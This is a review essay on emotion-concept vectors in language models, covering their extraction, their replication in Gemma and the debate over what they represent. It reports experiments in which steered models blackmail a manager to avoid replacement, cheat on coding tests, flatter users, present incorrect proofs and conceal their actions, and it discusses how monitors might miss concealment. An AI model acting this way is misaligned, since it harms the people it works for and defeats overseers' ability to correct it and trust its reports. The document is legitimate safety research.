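The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. They told the model never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

The first version of each vector, $v_e$, is the average activation over the stories for emotion $e$ minus the average across all 171 emotions. The researchers used only the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

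This vector could still pick up things unrelated to emotion. To reduce the problem, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions along which these varied (enough to account for half the variance), and removed them:

$$v'_e = v_e - UU^{\top}v_e$$

The columns of $U$ are the removed directions. The main findings also held when these directions were left in. Most experiments use a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

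Because the stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, the subtraction cancels much of what is specific to a topic, but not the circumstances that tend to go with an emotion. One topic is finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In a "desperate" story, a man is in the shop because his rent cheque has bounced. In a "happy" one, he is already having a perfect day. So the "desperate" vector could stand for a feeling, for being short of options, or for both.

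### Presence in other texts

Sofroniew and colleagues searched a large collection of documents not used to make the vectors. The passages that most strongly activated each vector illustrated the right emotion, although these examples alone don't show how many relevant passages the vector misses. The researchers also wrote 12 requests that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, a user who has been out of work for 18 months has just received an eviction notice. The vectors generally responded to the requests written for their emotions.

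The "loving" vector was active for all 12 requests, even when the user reported a break-in. The researchers measured it just before the reply from the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversation, and they suggest that the Assistant was about to respond with empathy. This is plausible, but if the vector may represent either the user's emotion or the Assistant's, an activation that doesn't fit the user can easily be counted as correct because it fits the Assistant.

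Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B, using new stories written by Claude. The passages where each vector was strongest were again mostly appropriate, but for 90 of the 171 vectors, the strongest single token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens more often, about two thirds of the time.

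Gemma's vectors also distinguished poorly between similar emotions. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages, and Hollowell describes all the fear vectors as behaving like a single detector of racing hearts. This overlap might be acceptable for near-synonyms, but it is a reason not to count 171 vectors as 171 concepts.

The test with 12 requests did not replicate, because the intended emotion's vector was not the most strongly activated for any of them. After an adjustment for each vector's usual level, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 for all 12, but Hollowell chose this adjustment after seeing the failure and treats the result only as a clue. The measurements also came from the end of the user's message, which had been a less informative position in Claude.

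### A dose of Tylenol

Sofroniew and colleagues tested abstraction with prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user has just taken Tylenol (paracetamol), feels great because the pain has gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose taken is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. In early layers, the activation of the "terrified" vector did not differ clearly between the two doses. In later layers, it was higher for the larger dose, especially just before the model's reply.

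The user sounds happy in both versions, so the vector can't be responding to frightened language. The model has to combine the number with the name of the drug and what it has learned about overdoses. Negation had a similar pattern. In early layers, an emotion's vector responded to the emotion word whether the user was "feeling" or "not feeling" it, but by late layers the response to "not feeling" had fallen almost to zero.

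This is good evidence of abstraction, but it makes the vector's content less certain, because nobody in the Tylenol prompt is terrified. The vector might represent the fear a reader would feel, the concern the Assistant is about to express, or simply danger.

The researchers also identified the words that each vector directly makes more likely. The "desperate" vector promotes "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "guilty" vector promotes "guilt" and "conscience". Since the researchers told the model to leave the emotion's name out of the stories, the vector's link to the name probably comes from the model's earlier training. In this respect, the vector resembles the neuron that fired for both pictures of Halle Berry and her written name.

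But a more superficial state that just prepares the model to write "desperate" could also promote the name. The late-layer feature for "hair" seems to prepare Gemma to write about hair in this way. The vector's effects on behaviour suggest that it does more than this. When the researchers strengthened it during a coding task, the model cheated more often, yet its text could read as calm and methodical. If the vector only promoted a word, we would expect it to change the model's wording more than its decision to cheat.

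Hollowell found that Gemma's vectors promoted words from several languages. The "loving" vector, for example, promoted the Portuguese word for "hearts". This suggests that the vectors may not be tied to English, but the evidence is weak because all the stories and human ratings were in English.

The relations between vectors also resemble those people perceive between emotions. The direction along which Claude's vectors vary most correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The second most variable direction correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. In Gemma, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67, but Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated because it depended on the layer and on using all 171 emotions.

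These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because in Gemma a 0.48 correlation with valence was already present in the vectors the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this, and they treat the similarity to human ratings as a sanity check.

### Preferences between activities

To test for a causal role, the researchers asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583.

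They then measured how strongly each activity activated each vector. Activation of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, and activation of the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74. Since these two were picked from 171 vectors, their correlations might be somewhat weaker for a new set of activities.

Next, the researchers added a vector to the activations for half of the activities and left the other half unchanged as a control. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering closely tracked each vector's original correlation with preference ($r = 0.85$).

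The result for all 35 vectors is the most convincing, because a general disturbance would not be expected to raise the ratings for some vectors and lower them for others in this pattern. However, the push was very strong, at half the typical size of an activation. The pattern also mostly separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, so it is better evidence for a representation of pleasantness than for 35 separate concepts.

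### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Other experiments used weaker pushes and tested more specific behaviour. In one, the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a company. Alex learns from emails that a new system is about to replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair. The experiment used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail the manager.

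In another experiment, the model has to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time. It can pass by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. This is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the manager or cheated when Sofroniew and colleagues steered it with a strength of 5% of the typical activation size.

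| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks with impossible requirements, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. The rate fell from about 65% to about 10% as the strength of "calm" increased over the same range.

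The researchers also tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased it, while steering away from them made the model harsher. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model explained how coincidences can mislead people. When steered towards "loving", it told the user that their art "connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding".

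Pleasantness alone doesn't explain these results, since "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. "Angry" increased it at low strengths but reduced it at high ones, where the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. An enraged person might do the same, but explanations like this are easy to find after seeing the result. Turning down "nervous" increased blackmail, which makes sense if nervous people hesitate, but if turning it up had increased blackmail, we could have said that nervous people panic. Predictions written down in advance would be better evidence.

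### Does the model depend on them?

Steering away from "desperate" pushes the activation in the opposite direction, which is different from removing the information. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tried removal in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, using two much smaller models, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They made vectors for eight emotions from labelled texts and studied how the models classified tweets as positive or negative.

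A probe given only the strengths of the eight vectors classified about 89% of tweets correctly for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. Khan and colleagues then removed the whole space that the vectors span. For comparison, they also removed random spaces, adjusting each removal so that it changed the activations by the same amount. Removing the emotion space reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. For sentences from film reviews, the extra reductions were only about 0.6 points and were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

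The emotion vectors contained most of the information needed for the task, but the models did almost as well without them. Perhaps they relied on other directions that carry the same information. In the steering tests, the original direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions moved the models' answers less than the most effective of 50 random control directions, but a version with the neutral-text components removed moved them more than any of the 50. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not established a uniquely emotional mechanism.

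This doesn't contradict the results for Claude, because Claude is a far more capable model and judging whether a tweet is positive may not require emotion concepts. But it does suggest removing desperation from Claude's activations during the blackmail test, with a matched random removal for comparison, to measure how much of the original 22% blackmail rate depends on it.

### Emotions or situations?

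Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors may instead capture features of situations, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a vector made from emotional stories would partly overlap with the model's representations of these features. Steering would work because of this overlap, even if no representation of an emotion drove the behaviour.

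Most of the evidence comes from the system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Positive emotion vectors made this model more likely to take destructive actions, while negative ones made it stop and think. Vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism also made it stop and think, even though perfectionism, unlike paranoia, isn't an emotional state. Peiris therefore suggests that the paranoia and perfectionism vectors both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context.

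In another episode, the model had to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed and dropped when it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this pattern easier to explain if the vectors track the stage the model has reached in the task. This argument seems less persuasive, since people also feel satisfied with wrong answers.

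Peiris also points to the model's calm tone when it cheats, arguing that if desperation were driving the model, increasing it should make the model sound desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude instead that a representation of an emotion can affect behaviour without showing in the text. People can certainly do desperate things while sounding composed. But if the vector counts as desperation whether or not the model sounds desperate, its effect on tone can't be evidence either way.

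The two proposals may be closer than they appear, because desperation usually consists largely of running out of options. To tell them apart, researchers would need stories that contain the emotion or the situation but not both, such as one about a condemned prisoner who is at peace and another about someone frantic over which hat to wear. If the "desperate" vector were more active in the prisoner's story, it would be tracking the lack of options.

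Peiris suggests a different test, of whether the emotion vectors respond when the model conceals what it is doing. The system card describes such episodes, but it analyses them with sparse-autoencoder features, such as one for avoiding suspicion, and doesn't report the emotion vectors. If the vectors stayed flat while those features were strongly active, a monitor based on the vectors could miss the behaviour. That would matter a great deal for safety, but the vectors could still represent emotions without covering everything.

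A second proposed test would examine the vectors' causal role more directly by checking whether features for cheating become active before the "desperate" vector rises. If they do, desperation is less likely to be what starts the cheating.

### Whose emotion?

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the operative emotion at each token, meaning the one most relevant to the current text and what comes next. They don't persistently track any one character's feelings. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector becomes more active while the model reads an email in which the manager begs a colleague to keep his affair secret, and again when Alex considers its own options.

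The same vector can therefore represent an emotion of the user, the Assistant or a character in a story. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. The vectors' strengths at the end of the message had almost no correlation with their strengths just before the reply ($r = 0.11$). The strengths just before the reply predicted its emotional content much better than those at the end of the message.

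The researchers also looked for a state that would record a character's emotion even when the text was about something else. They trained a classifier to choose between 15 emotions in dialogues where characters expressed, hid or simply didn't mention what they felt. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% across the types of dialogue, compared with less than 7% for chance. But on ordinary documents, its strongest activations were weak and had little to do with emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

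The model can still match each emotion to the person who feels it. In 16 scenarios, two people felt different emotions. When the text later referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in later layers, while activation of the other emotion's vector stayed low. The model's attention heads probably retrieve the emotion from earlier in the text.

This is some evidence of recombination, because the model can connect an emotion with different people. But the vector for fear doesn't specify who is afraid or of whom, so something else would have to distinguish "Anji is afraid of Bryce" from "Bryce is afraid of Anji". Researchers could also test whether the model uses the vector in thoughts where nobody is afraid, such as the thought that fear helps animals survive. If it didn't, the vector would look more like a tool for modelling characters than a concept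 of fear.

### Could a vector be wrong?

If a vector represents whichever emotion is relevant to the upcoming text, it is hard to see how it could be wrong, because the vector influences what the model writes and so can help make that emotion relevant. For example, if the "angry" vector becomes active for no good reason and the model then writes something angry, the vector counts as correct by this standard.

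A representation with narrower content, such as "this character is afraid", can be wrong, because the character may only be pretending. Researchers could look for stories where the model misjudges a character's emotion, and then apply Harding's test for misrepresentation.

Until we settle what a vector represents, we can't tell which of its activations are mistakes. The rise in the "satisfied" vector during the incorrect proof was a mistake if the vector represents success, but may have been correct if it represents the Assistant's attitude. In Gemma, a patent for a combustion engine was among the passages that most strongly activated both the "desperate" and "surprised" vectors. The vectors may have misrepresented the patent, or they may also respond to something unrelated to emotion.

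### One state or several?

An average over 1,200 stories need not correspond to any single state the network uses. Suppose half of the "desperate" stories mention a racing heart, which produces the activation $(1, 0)$, and the other half contain pleading, which produces $(0, 1)$. The average is $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$. Both kinds of story would activate this vector, and steering with it would make both features more likely in the network's output, even if the network had no state for desperation itself.

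Sofroniew and colleagues found signs that the model has more than one representation of each emotion. Early layers encode the emotional tone of individual words, and later layers encode the emotion relevant to what the model is about to write. In dialogues, the directions for the current speaker's emotions were almost at right angles to those for the other speaker's, although the relations among emotions were similar in both sets. Directions from dialogues between two unnamed people followed the same pattern, so neither set was specific to the Assistant or the user.

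So the vector for desperation is at best one part of a distributed representation. To find out whether the parts work together, researchers could change the state for the other speaker's emotion and check whether the state for the reply changes to suit it. They could also split the vector into smaller features and steer with each one separately. If only the feature for urgency made blackmail more likely, "desperate" would be a misleading label for the cause.

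### Representing an emotion and having one

A novelist can represent a character's rage without being angry. Similarly, a vector that becomes active when Claude reads about a frightened character shows that Claude represents fear, not that Claude is afraid. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) draws this distinction for its own results, which concern emotion expressed in text, and warns against treating probe results as evidence of human-like emotional understanding.

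Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat like a person under the influence of an emotion, and that representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. They compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. The vectors seem to come largely from pretraining, when the model learned to predict what people and characters would do. Hollowell's results support this, because the version of Gemma in that study hadn't been trained as an assistant.

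The researchers respond to the objection that this is only role-play by arguing that the Assistant is the character through which the model does its work, so whatever shapes the character also shapes what users get. This is a good reason to study the vectors, but it applies to any trait a model can portray. For example, a representation of hunger might make the Assistant recommend more restaurants, but few people would call the model functionally hungry.

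In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the word "functional". They argue that the study treats an emotion's function as sorting situations and shaping outputs, which is only a fragment of what emotions do in people and animals. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) is more willing to accept a limited form of functional emotion. It says the representations meet some but not all of the published conditions for representation in systems like Claude, and distinguishes having these representations from having an emotional character, in Aristotle's sense of a lasting disposition.

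Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas Claude's emotion vectors mostly reflect the sentence it is processing. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that persistence may be the wrong test for a transformer, which can retrieve the bad news whenever it becomes relevant. But a person can also remember being sad yesterday without being sad now. To show that Claude has something closer to a mood, researchers would need to find that bad news early in a conversation changes its later decisions about unrelated matters.
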